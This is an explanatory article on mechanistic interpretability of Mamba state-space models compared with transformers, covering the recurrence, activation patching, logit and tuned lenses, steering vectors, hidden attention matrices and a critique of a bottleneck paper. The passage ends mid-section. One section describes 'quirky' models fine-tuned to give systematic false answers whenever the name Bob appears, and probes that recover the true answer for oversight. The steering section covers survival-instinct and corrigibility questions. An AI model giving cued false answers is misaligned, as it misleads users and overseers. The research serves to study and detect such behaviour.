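# Mechanistic interpretability of Mamba and other selective state-space models, compared with transformers

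## How transformers and Mamba carry information through a text

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities inside a neural network carry a piece of information and which operations turn them into the network's output. Researchers developed most of its methods for transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Mamba is a family of state-space language models. These models are recurrent, meaning that they carry information through a text in a fixed-size memory, which they update once per token (a word or a piece of one). *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the first version and reported that a model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to several large hybrid models that now combine recurrent layers with attention.

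According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), interpretability research still focuses mostly on transformers, although dedicated tools for Mamba exist. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists basic questions that did not arise in studies of transformers, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace a cause through a series of state updates.

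Transformers and Mamba both take the tokens so far and output a probability for every possible next token. Both turn each token into a vector and compute the prediction from the vector at the last position. In between, information about earlier tokens has to reach later positions, and the two designs move it differently.

### The transformer

A transformer holds one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary item. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the final vector is the embedding plus all the layers' updates.

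A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the layer's token mixer, meaning the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. From the residual vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. With Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values, and d_k for the length of a key:

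weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k),  output = weights · V

The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Row i, column j gives the share that position i takes from position j.

The second part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a pair of large matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately, so it does not move information between positions.

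When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token. Gu and Dao write that attention, unlike recurrent models, "explicitly does not compress context at all".

The cache is useful for interpretability because each entry belongs to a known layer and position. The key and value that position 5 produced in layer 12 stay unchanged for the rest of the text. A researcher can test whether position 9 depends on them by setting one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which removes the link from 5 to 9 in that head. However, the key and value also carry information from positions 1 to 4, because earlier attention layers have already added it to the residual vector from which they are computed.

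### One token through a Mamba block

Mamba has the same residual stream as a transformer but uses different layers to update it. Mamba-1, the 2023 version, has no attention and no separate MLP. It stacks blocks of a single type, and Gu and Dao use two of them in place of each transformer layer. With a residual stream of width D, two blocks have about 12D² parameters, the same as one transformer layer's attention and MLP combined.

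The steps below follow one token through a Mamba-1 block, using the matrix names from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024).

1. Two input projections each expand the residual vector from D to 2D numbers. The first, W_a, feeds the main path; the second, W_g, feeds the output gate. Each of the 2D numbers on the main path is a channel.
2. The short convolution takes a weighted sum, channel by channel, of the current token's value and those of the three tokens before it. A SiLU function follows, which lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the result as a local memory.
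3. From this convolved vector the block computes three further quantities with linear projections: Δ (one positive number for each channel), B and C (one vector each, which all channels share).
4. Each channel updates its recurrent state. Part of the old state fades, and the block writes the new input into it. Δ sets the strength of both, and B sets how the input spreads over the state.
5. The block reads from the updated state by taking its product with C. This leaves one number per channel.
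6. The output gate multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number from the W_g path, after a SiLU.
7. An output projection, W_o, shrinks the 2D numbers back to D, and the block adds them to the residual stream.

Other positions enter only in the short convolution and the recurrence. Everything else acts on the current token alone, much as an MLP does.

The literature uses "gate" for two parts of the block. The selection gate, Δ, changes what the state retains for all later tokens. The output gate scales what the block passes on at the current token without changing the state. Gu and Dao tested the two separately on Selective Copying, a synthetic task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy on this task came from selection. A block with the output gate but an older, non-selective recurrence reached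 56.4%, while the selective recurrence reached 97.0% without an output gate and 99.8% inside the full Mamba block.

Many papers use "hidden state", or the letter h, for either of Mamba's two carriers of information. Sen Sharma and colleagues use it for the residual vector, while Gu and Dao use it for the recurrent state. Two experiments described as patching "the hidden state" may therefore have changed different things.

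### The recurrence, with three tokens worked by hand

For a single channel, the update and the read-out are

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here t counts tokens. x_t is the channel's input at token t, a single number output by the short convolution. h_t is the channel's recurrent state, a list of N numbers (usually 16 in Mamba-1) that starts at zero. A is a list of N negative numbers, one for each slot of the state, learned in training and the same for every text. Gu and Dao initialise them at −1, −2, −3, ..., so that the slots decay at different rates. Δ_t is the selection gate, a positive number. Each entry of exp(Δ_t A) therefore lies between 0 and 1 and gives the fraction of that slot's old value that is kept. B_t is a list of N numbers that weight the input for each slot, and the whole term Δ_t B_t x_t is the token's write. The read-out y_t is the sum of the slots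 weighted by C_t, another list of N numbers.

Earlier state-space models used the same kind of equation but fixed Δ, B and C after training, so they processed a filler word and a telephone number in the same way. Mamba instead computes all three from the current input. A itself does not depend on the input, but it acts only through the product Δ_t A, so the decay still varies from token to token.

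In this example, a channel has a single slot, with A = −1 and B = C = 1 throughout. Its three inputs are 2, 1 and 1, and its gates are 1, 0.1 and 1.

| Token | Input x | Gate Δ | Fraction of old state kept | Carried over | Written | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.810 | 0.1 | 1.910 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.703 | 1 | 1.703 |

Because C is 1, the outputs equal the states. Tokens 2 and 3 have the same input, so only the gate, Δ, makes their effects differ. At token 2, the small Δ keeps nine tenths of the old state and writes the input at a tenth of its strength, so the model nearly skips the token. At token 3, the large Δ erases almost two thirds of the old state and writes the input at full strength. Because Δ controls both erasing and writing, the model cannot use this channel to write token 3 strongly and also preserve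 what it stored from token 1. It needs other channels with different gates, or other slots with slower decay, to do both.

The 2023 paper by Gu and Dao gives a different rule, zero-order hold, which multiplies the write by (exp(Δ_t A) − 1)/A instead of Δ_t. With that rule the three states are 1.264, 1.239 and 1.088. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 always used the simpler factor Δ_t, and they derive it. The choice affects how one interprets the gate. With A = −1 and B = 1, the fraction kept and the weight of the new input sum to 1 under zero-order hold, so the update is a weighted average of old and new, as in older gated recurrent networks. Under the code's rule they do not sum to 1, and a Δ above 1 gives the input a weight above 1.

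### Mamba-2 and its relatives

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads of typically 64 or 128. All channels in a head share one Δ, and A is a single number per head, so the head's entire state decays at one rate. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own Δ and each slot in its state has its own decay rate. Dao and Gu accept some loss of expressive power in exchange for faster training. The change also makes the model easier to interpret, because each layer has a few dozen gates to examine instead of thousands.

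A head's state is then an N × P matrix, where P is the number of channels. Each token adds the rank-one matrix Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ to it, which contains the product of every entry of B_t with every entry of the head's input vector x_t, scaled by Δ_t. Dao and Gu match C to the query in attention, B to the key and x to the value. But in the standard design, all heads (or all heads in a group) share B and C, so the match between token i's C and token j's B is the same for each of them. These heads differ only in how fast their states decay and in what they store. Transformer heads usually have their own queries, and often their own keys too.

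Mamba-2 also computes Δ, B and C directly from the block's input, in parallel with the main path. Mamba-1 computes them after the short convolution, so a gate value can reflect the three preceding tokens even within a single block. Dao and Gu also added a normalisation step to Mamba-2, after the output gate, because larger models trained unstably.

Two other recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, also appear often in the literature. Like Mamba, Gated DeltaNet makes one rank-one write to its state per token. But it first removes some of what the state already holds under the new token's key, so a write can replace an old value, whereas Mamba can only add to a decaying sum. RWKV starts from an approximation of attention, and its 2023 version was less selective than Mamba because its decay rates did not depend on the input.

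In Mamba-3, the newest version, Lahoti and colleagues include a share of the previous token's write in each update, add rotations to the state, and alternate the recurrent blocks with ordinary MLPs. They also report that their model can do without the short convolution. A finding about "Mamba" may therefore concern a component that only some versions have.

### The basic tools

Activation patching tests whether an internal quantity has a causal effect on the output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, takes an activation from one run, inserts it into the other and watches the prediction. Sen Sharma and colleagues used a clean prompt, "Michael Jordan professionally played" (basketball), and a corrupted one with Pelé as the subject (soccer). In a third run the model processes the Pelé prompt while one activation keeps its value from the Jordan run. If p is the probability of "basketball",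 the indirect effect of that activation is

(p in the patched run − p in the corrupted run) / (p in the clean run − p in the corrupted run)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or transplant. It can target a residual vector, the output of a block, a recurrent state or a gate. For example, *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) copied only the Δ values at the ten digits of a phone number from one run to another.

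Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The crudest method sets an activation to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so the damage can come as much from the unfamiliar input as from the lost information. Many researchers therefore substitute an average. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's activation at the input to the short convolution with the mean activation there over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which stops the token from passing anything specific through that block's mixer.

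A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Yarden and colleagues, for example, filled a list with names and professions and trained linear probes to predict which of 20 professions belonged to a particular name from a flattened snapshot of the recurrent state. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but only an intervention such as patching can show whether the model uses it.

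Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address another difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name what it stands for. In a transformer, the SAE's input is usually a residual vector or an MLP output. A recurrent state is a table, so the method needs some adaptation. *WriteSAE* (2026) includes a baseline that flattens one head's state into a single vector and trains a dictionary of 2,048 features on it, with 32 active at a time. As with probes, a good reconstruction is weak evidence until someone puts it back into the model and checks the output.

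### What becomes of a single token

The final state in the worked example, 1.703, splits exactly into 0.666 from token 1, 0.037 from token 2 and 1 from token 3, because the recurrence is linear in its inputs. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) collects the corresponding weights for all pairs of positions into a hidden attention matrix. Splitting the state this way requires a record of the gates at every step, because the state itself stores only the sum.

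If token 2 has a gate of 1 instead of 0.1, the final state is 1.639, a change of about 4%, but token 1 now contributes 0.271 and token 2 contributes 0.368. The two runs end with nearly the same number even though the tokens contribute quite different amounts, so the sum reveals little about what went into it. A real state has many slots and channels, and tokens with different B vectors spread over them differently, so C can partly separate them. Still, no slot is reserved for one token. In the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 that *WriteSAE* examines, a head's state has 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers at every point in the text. An attention head with keys and values of length 64 stores that many after 64 tokens and adds more with each further token.

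The main difference for a transformer method applied to Mamba is that information from an earlier token reaches a later position as part of a merged state, with no stored entry for that token alone. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replicate the standard experiment of cutting one link between two positions. They computed token k's exact contribution to the recurrence's output at token q and subtracted it, but Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from token k. The short convolution had already spread that information over the next three positions, which then wrote it into the state themselves. The SiLU after the convolution makes it impossible to calculate exactly how much they contributed. Sen Sharma and colleagues could still run a coarser experiment that blocked a token's influence on all later positions at once. Because this also disturbs every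 position in between, they make no strong claim about a special role for the prompt's last token, unlike earlier work on transformers.

A second complication is that an intermediate result can be stored in more than one place. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses a prompt that asks what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle. To answer, a model needs the concept Washington, which the prompt never mentions. In Mamba that concept could be in the residual stream, the recurrent state or both, and a tool that inspects only residual vectors would miss part of it. Researchers who want to see or change the state at every token also generally have to run slower code, because Gu and Dao's fast implementation computes the states in on-chip memory and writes out only the results.

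The table below compares transformers with Mamba, one transformer component at a time. It omits Mamba's short convolution and output gate because a standard attention layer has neither.

| In a transformer | Nearest counterpart in Mamba | Limits of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The hidden attention matrix, which a researcher can compute from Δ, A, B and C after a run | Its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1; it covers the recurrence but not the short convolution |
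| Attention head | In Mamba-2, a head of 64 or 128 channels with one Δ; in Mamba-1, a single channel | Heads or channels share B and C, so they differ mainly in decay and in what they store |
| KV cache | The recurrent state, in the sense that both hold the past | No counterpart to the separate entry for each token; the state has a fixed size and mixes its contents |
| MLP | None as a separate module in Mamba-1 or the standard Mamba-2; the block's projections and output gate do similar work on each token | Mamba-3 has ordinary MLPs between its recurrent blocks |
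| Residual stream | The residual stream | A direct match: one vector per position, to which every block adds its output |

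## Intermediate predictions, probes and steering in the residual stream

Mamba and transformers both have layers that add their outputs to a residual stream, and several widely used interpretability tools require little else. These tools decode the residual vector into words, train a classifier on it or add another vector to it. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first systematic test of such tools on recurrent language models. They tried three tools on Mamba and RWKV, with only light changes to the existing code, and most worked. They did not look for circuits, the step-by-step mechanisms behind a particular behaviour.

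### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let r_ℓ be the residual vector at one position before layer ℓ, and F_ℓ the update that this layer adds, so that r_(ℓ+1) = r_ℓ + F_ℓ. After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which produces one score (a logit) for each vocabulary item. Written from layer ℓ onwards, the whole computation is

logits = Norm[r_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + ... + F_L] W_U

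The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for the transformer GPT-2, sets all the remaining updates to zero:

LogitLens(r_ℓ) = Norm[r_ℓ] W_U

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped early. Repeating it at every layer shows how the prediction develops. The method assumes that each layer normalises its own input but not the running sum itself, which is true of Mamba and nearly all recent transformers.

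The logit lens is unreliable even on transformers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that it consistently put too much probability on some words and too little on others. They attribute these failures to two causes. Later layers may add updates whose average is far from zero, so skipping them gives the final step a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. Models also represent the same information differently at different depths, while W_U fits only the last layer.

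Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix M_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(r_ℓ) = LogitLens(M_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train M_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A lens trained on the true next token instead could have learned to extract information that the model never uses.

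A lens could still use directions that later layers don't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output, replaced the residual vector's component along each one with its average, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small transformer, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

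### What the lenses show in Mamba

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. They compared these with lenses for Pythia transformers by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual next token. All the models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, so differences in training data cannot explain the results.

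In Mamba, as in transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Mamba therefore also builds its prediction gradually in the residual stream.

The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's, but the two were similar in later layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to tied embeddings, meaning that the Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score vocabulary items at the end. Before the first block, the residual vector at the word "like" is the embedding of "like". Multiplying it by the same matrix tends to give "like" itself the highest score, so the lens returns the input token instead of a guess at the next one. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, even the tuned lens decoded the early layers to the input tokens.

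That pattern fits the explanation well, but Paulo and colleagues did not compare tied and untied versions of the same Mamba. They also found that, at all sizes, Mamba's tuned lenses had higher perplexity than the other models' lenses at the same relative depth. They suggest tied embeddings as the reason for this, but only as a hypothesis. The effect does not require recurrence, since Belrose and colleagues had already found that in two transformers, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

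The early-layer curves therefore don't show that Mamba starts predicting later than a transformer does. A lens also misses anything that the model holds only in its recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues measured only perplexity, which doesn't show whether the directions that influence a Mamba lens's predictions also influence Mamba's own. Testing that would require the kind of ablation that Belrose and colleagues ran on Pythia.

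### Steering with contrastive activation addition

A lens leaves the model's computation as it is. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues developed on transformers, changes it by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. To build the vector for a behaviour z at layer ℓ, a researcher runs the model on many pairs of prompts, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

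v_ℓ = mean(r_ℓ given z) − mean(r_ℓ given not z)

During generation, the researcher adds m·v_ℓ to the stream, with m usually between −3 and 3. A positive m should make the behaviour more likely and a negative m less likely.

Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), survival instinct, hallucination and sycophancy. In one question, the model is told of a plan to make it speak in more slang and asked whether it consents. The two prompts in a pair differ in the answer letter, A or B, and the averages use the activations at that letter's position.

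Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer of similar size that was also trained on SlimPajama, and fine-tuned both on the same chat data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. In both models, steering vectors worked best when added in the middle layers.

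At about 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less than Llama 2 to steering on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. But positive and negative values of m consistently pushed RWKV-v5 in opposite directions across the layers, while Llama 2 responded more erratically.

These experiments show that a difference of averages in Mamba's stream can change its answers, but not that Mamba is harder to steer. For every value of m, Paulo and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect, so 0.15 and 0.2 are best cases. They also did not rescale the vectors, because the typical size of activations differs between models, so the same m may not steer each model equally strongly. A shift in the choice between A and B is also a narrow outcome, and it does not show whether the vector represents something like a survival instinct or a more superficial property of the chosen answers.

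### Probes on models tuned to answer falsely

The third test is whether a model's activations still contain the right answer when its output is wrong. This matters for oversight because a person who can't check an answer might be able to read the truth from the activations. Mallen and Belrose had built "quirky" transformers for this purpose, fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears.

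Paulo and colleagues made eleven quirky versions each of Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, one per task. The tasks ranged from recognising sentiment to arithmetic, and each had two possible labels. Paulo and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, counting only cases where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. On these cases, 1 means the probe's ranking matches the truth, 0 means it matches Bob's errors, and 0.5 is chance.

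Averaged over the eleven tasks, the probes trained this way scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. The simplest probe, whose direction is the average activation for true examples minus the average for false ones, was among the best, with 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Paulo and colleagues' summary table seems to show a far larger gap between the models for logistic regression on contrast pairs, 0.76 against 0.52. The 0.52 looks like a copying error, because it is BTLM's score on a single task, and their full results give BTLM an average of 0.71 for that method.

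The averages combine very different results across tasks. The mean over all methods was 0.92 for both models on sentiment, but about 0.5, no better than guessing, on modular addition and squaring. Mamba's own answers to hard squaring questions with Alice in the prompt scored 0.77, so the model had some ability that the probes did not detect.

Paulo and colleagues also used the same probes to detect unusual examples. They combined each example's probe scores from all layers and measured how far these scores lay from the usual pattern for easy Alice questions. This distance distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

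On many tasks, probes can still recover the true answer from Mamba's residual stream after it has been fine-tuned to give a false one, much as they can in a transformer. However, these models were trained to give false answers in response to a fixed cue, using a light fine-tuning method (LoRA) that trains only small additions to the weights. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might represent the truth differently. The probes also do not show how Mamba computes the true label.

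### Activation subspace bottlenecks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that Mamba forces its information through a bottleneck late in the network, and that widening this bottleneck improves the model without retraining. Their procedure for Mamba-130M, which has 24 blocks numbered 0 to 23, has four steps.

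1. They pick a block. A technique called stochastic parameter decomposition rewrites the model's weights as a sum of components, of which only a few matter for any one input. From this they compute an entropy for each block, meant to capture how diverse the information passing through it is. It peaks in block 20 at 1.19, against 1.02 in block 19 and 0.92 in block 21.
2. They pick coordinates within the block. From the hidden attention matrix they derive one weight per token, and they use these weights to add up the block's activation vectors over a text. Each of the 768 resulting numbers counts as an "activation subspace". They label the 668 that vary most between texts "delta-sensitive", after the selection gate Δ.
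3. They set each of the 668 to zero in turn and measure how often the model's top guess for the next token is right. Removing any one of 435 coordinates costs at least 2%, and removing any one of another 155 changes little. The other 78 do harm, since accuracy rises without them.
4. They multiply the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2 whenever the model runs. They chose these factors by trying values from 0.1 to 100 on text from the Pile.

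Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks, which cover question answering, reasoning, instruction following and long inputs. They tuned the intervention once per model on the Pile, rather than for each benchmark. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, the steered Mamba-130M scored 92% and the original 84%. In the slides for the paper, they place the bottleneck at 83% to 90% of the depth in Mamba models of five sizes.

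The gain is weak evidence for the explanation. The intervention scales 590 of 768 coordinates, more than three quarters, so the passage isn't narrow. The procedure also doesn't tie these coordinates closely to the selection gate. Step 2 measures how much a coordinate varies between texts, not how it responds to a change in Δ, and one of the models Mohan and colleagues steer, Hyena, is a convolutional language model with no Δ. They call the scaled vector the model's hidden state, but it has 768 numbers per token, which is the width of the residual stream, while the recurrent state of one block in this model has 1,536 channels with 16 slots each. The intervention most likely scales what block 20 adds to the stream.

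Their own comparisons on Mamba-130M are hard to fit together:

| Intervention | Measured on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the 590 coordinates by 1.5 | Pile | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Multiply the 590 coordinates by 2 | Pile | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Multiply the 590 coordinates by 5 | Pile | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Steer delta-sensitive coordinates in block 20 | IFEval (instruction following) | 72.5% | 72.5% |
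| Steer random coordinates in block 20 | IFEval | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Steer delta-sensitive coordinates in block 19 | IFEval | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Remove delta-sensitive coordinates in block 20 | Pile | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Remove random coordinates in block 20 | Pile | 63.5% | 50.0% |

The best factor, 5, raises performance on the Pile by 1.5 percentage points. A factor of 2 raises it slightly, but a factor of 1.5 lowers it by 4 points, even though 1.5 lies between 1 (no change) and 2. This irregular pattern suggests that measurement noise is larger than the 1.5-point gain. If so, the 2% threshold in step 3 may not separate the coordinates reliably either.

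The IFEval rows give some support to the choice of block and coordinates, because the same steering hurts performance when applied in other places. But steering in the chosen place only matches the unmodified model, while Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% improvement on this benchmark elsewhere in the paper.

The last two rows raise the biggest difficulty, because accuracy rises by 14.5 points when Mohan and colleagues remove the chosen coordinates together. If these coordinates carry useful information that needs more room, amplifying them should help and removing them should hurt. Mohan and colleagues reply that block 20 over-concentrates information, so both amplifying and removing its activations can relieve the problem. An account that predicts an improvement either way is difficult to test. It is also hard to reconcile with step 3, where removing most of these coordinates one at a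 time lowered accuracy, and with another of their experiments, where disturbing delta-sensitive coordinates raised Mamba's perplexity by 46% to 475% on all nine kinds of fact they tried.

It is unclear how to interpret the entropy measure, because the paper identifies the bottleneck by a peak in entropy, while the slides describe low entropy as the sign of one.

As a further check, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It scored 82% on a long-input question-answering task, compared with 66.7% for the original. Stable-Mamba has three parallel recurrences with different decay rates, additional gates, some sparse attention and several other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to a wider passage at block 20. The evidence suggests only that rescaling one late block may help some small models on some tasks, and this needs replication with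 error bars.

Mohan and colleagues also compare circuits in Mamba with those in a transformer. They report scores of 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.23 for functional similarity and 0.57 for "architectural equivalence", and find that only 5% of features transfer between the two models. Going by their names, activation similarity compares patterns of activity and functional similarity compares the effects of those patterns. Mohan and colleagues conclude that features which look the same often encode different information. However, they don't define the three scores or report them for two unrelated networks or two separately trained transformers, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.23 is low. Their transformer, GPT-2 Small, was also trained on different text than Mamba, which alone could lower the scores. The paper also gives a figure of 78%, separate from the 0.78 score, for how consistently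 Mamba's circuits respond to different kinds of text. Comparisons based on sparse autoencoders, covered later, instead match individual features across architectures.

### Where the match with transformers ends

A transformer layer adds two separate updates to the stream, one from attention and one from the MLP. A researcher can apply a lens between the two, or remove one and keep the other, and so find out which of them changed the prediction. A Mamba block adds a single update:

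F = W_o [y ⊙ SiLU(W_g r)]

Here y is the output of the recurrence, r is the block's normalised input, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the SiLU term is the output gate. Suppose one channel of y is 3, of which 2 comes from earlier tokens, and the gate is 0.5. The channel passes on 1.5, of which 1.0 is attributable to the earlier tokens if the gate is held fixed. If a different current token lowers the gate to 0.1, the same 2 contributes only 0.2. Setting y to zero removes the whole update, including whatever the block did with the current token. A lens can therefore show that the prediction changed at block 30, but not how much of the change came from fetching information and how much from processing it.

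Edits to the residual stream also spread differently in the two architectures. In a transformer, an edit at position 5 changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that position. Later tokens may attend to these, but the next layer's keys and values for positions 1 to 4 stay the same. In Mamba, the edited vector passes through the next block's short convolution and affects Δ, B and C. The edit therefore changes both what position 5 writes to the recurrent state and how much information from earlier positions the block keeps. A steering vector meant to make the output slightly more polite could also make the model lose information from the prompt.

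The effect also builds up when a researcher steers at every token, as Paulo and colleagues did. In a channel with one slot, A = −1, B = 1 and a gate that stays at 0.1, raising the input by 1 at each token shifts the state by 0.1 after one token, 0.66 after ten and 1.05 in the long run. Half of the shift remains seven tokens after the steering stops. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found that steering the stream and the recurrent state together had less effect than the sum of their individual effects. To separate an edit's direct effect on the stream from its effect through memory, a researcher has to save the recurrent states and the short convolution's inputs from an unedited run and restore them at each later token.

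## Attention matrices recovered from the recurrence

Mamba's recurrence determines how much each earlier input contributes to each later output, although it never scores one position against another as attention does. Ali and colleagues' hidden attention matrix gives this contribution for every pair of positions, in the same layout as an attention pattern. The matrix is exact for the recurrence alone. But a Mamba block also transforms the data before and after the recurrence, so a weight in the matrix does not by itself measure a word's influence on a prediction.

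### Unrolling the recurrence

Starting from an empty state, the first three states of one channel are

h_1 = Δ_1 B_1 x_1

h_2 = exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + Δ_2 B_2 x_2

h_3 = exp(Δ_3 A) exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + exp(Δ_3 A) Δ_2 B_2 x_2 + Δ_3 B_3 x_3

Each input keeps its own term, and every later token multiplies that term by one more decay. Reading the state with C_i gives

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij x_j,  α_ij = C_i [exp(Δ_(j+1) A) ··· exp(Δ_i A)] Δ_j B_j

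When j = i, no decay has happened yet and the bracket drops out. When j is later than i, the weight is zero. For the three-token example from the first section, with A = −1, B = C = 1 and gates of 1, 0.1 and 1, the matrix is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0.905 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.005 |
| Output 3 | 0.333 | 0.037 | 1 | 1.370 |

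The weight 0.333 is the product of the decays at tokens 2 and 3, exp(−0.1) × exp(−1). Applying the third row to the inputs 2, 1 and 1 gives 0.666 + 0.037 + 1 = 1.703, the same output as before.

The rows don't have to sum to 1, and the weights can be negative. Setting B_1 to −1 turns 0.333 into −0.333. If the channel has more than one slot, their contributions can also cancel. Suppose it has two slots with A = −1 and A = −2, B is 1 for both, and C_3 is (1, −1). The third row is then 0.222, 0.023 and 0, with most of the weight on the first token and none on the current one. Both slots hold the same amount of the newest input, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The older inputs have faded at different rates in the two slots, so they don't cancel completely.

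### Comparison with softmax attention

Ali and colleagues rewrite α_ij as a product of three factors: a query C_i, a decay that depends on all the tokens from j+1 to i, and a key Δ_j B_j. A transformer head has no such decay factor, because its score for a pair of positions depends only on the query and the key.

In softmax attention, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others, because the weights must sum to 1. In Mamba, doubling B_1 doubles the first column of the matrix and leaves the other columns unchanged. Only the selection gate has a similar effect. A larger Δ_3 strengthens the third input and weakens the first two, but within the recurrence an early token cannot weaken a later one.

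An attention head can give almost all its weight to a token at any distance, whereas an input to a Mamba slot decays at a rate that depends on the gates at later tokens. With A = −1, an input from 1,000 tokens ago keeps 37% of its strength if the gates since then average 0.001, but less than 0.005% if they average 0.01. A larger C cannot recover that input selectively, because it amplifies everything in the slot equally.

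Ali and colleagues see a possible strength in this dependence on the tokens in between. In their example, a model reads zeros and ones and must count the current run of ones. One recurrent channel can do this if a one adds to the state and a zero resets it. They prove that a single attention head with no information about token order cannot. The head gives the same output for 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 because both strings contain the same tokens and end in a one, but the right answers are 2 and 1. Real transformers do have information about token order, and the proof leaves out Mamba's form for the decay, exp(ΔA), which can approach zero but never reach it. The example therefore shows a use for input-dependent decay, but not that Mamba as a whole can compute more than a transformer.

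A transformer has one attention matrix per head, while Mamba-1 has one per channel. The 130-million-parameter Mamba has 24 blocks of 1,536 channels, so it produces 36,864 matrices for a single text. The matrices within a block follow a common pattern because the channels share B and C.

Ali and colleagues plotted matrices from this model next to attention patterns from Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. The two looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. But they took absolute values and rescaled the Mamba matrices before plotting, which hides negative weights and differences in overall size. In the first version of their paper, they also report that the vectors of different image patches stay less alike in a vision Mamba than in a vision transformer. They attribute this to the missing softmax, although the two models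 also differ in other ways, including depth.

### The shared decay in Mamba-2

Because the entire state of a Mamba-2 head decays at one rate, the factor a_t = exp(Δ_t A) is the same for every slot and can move outside the sum over slots:

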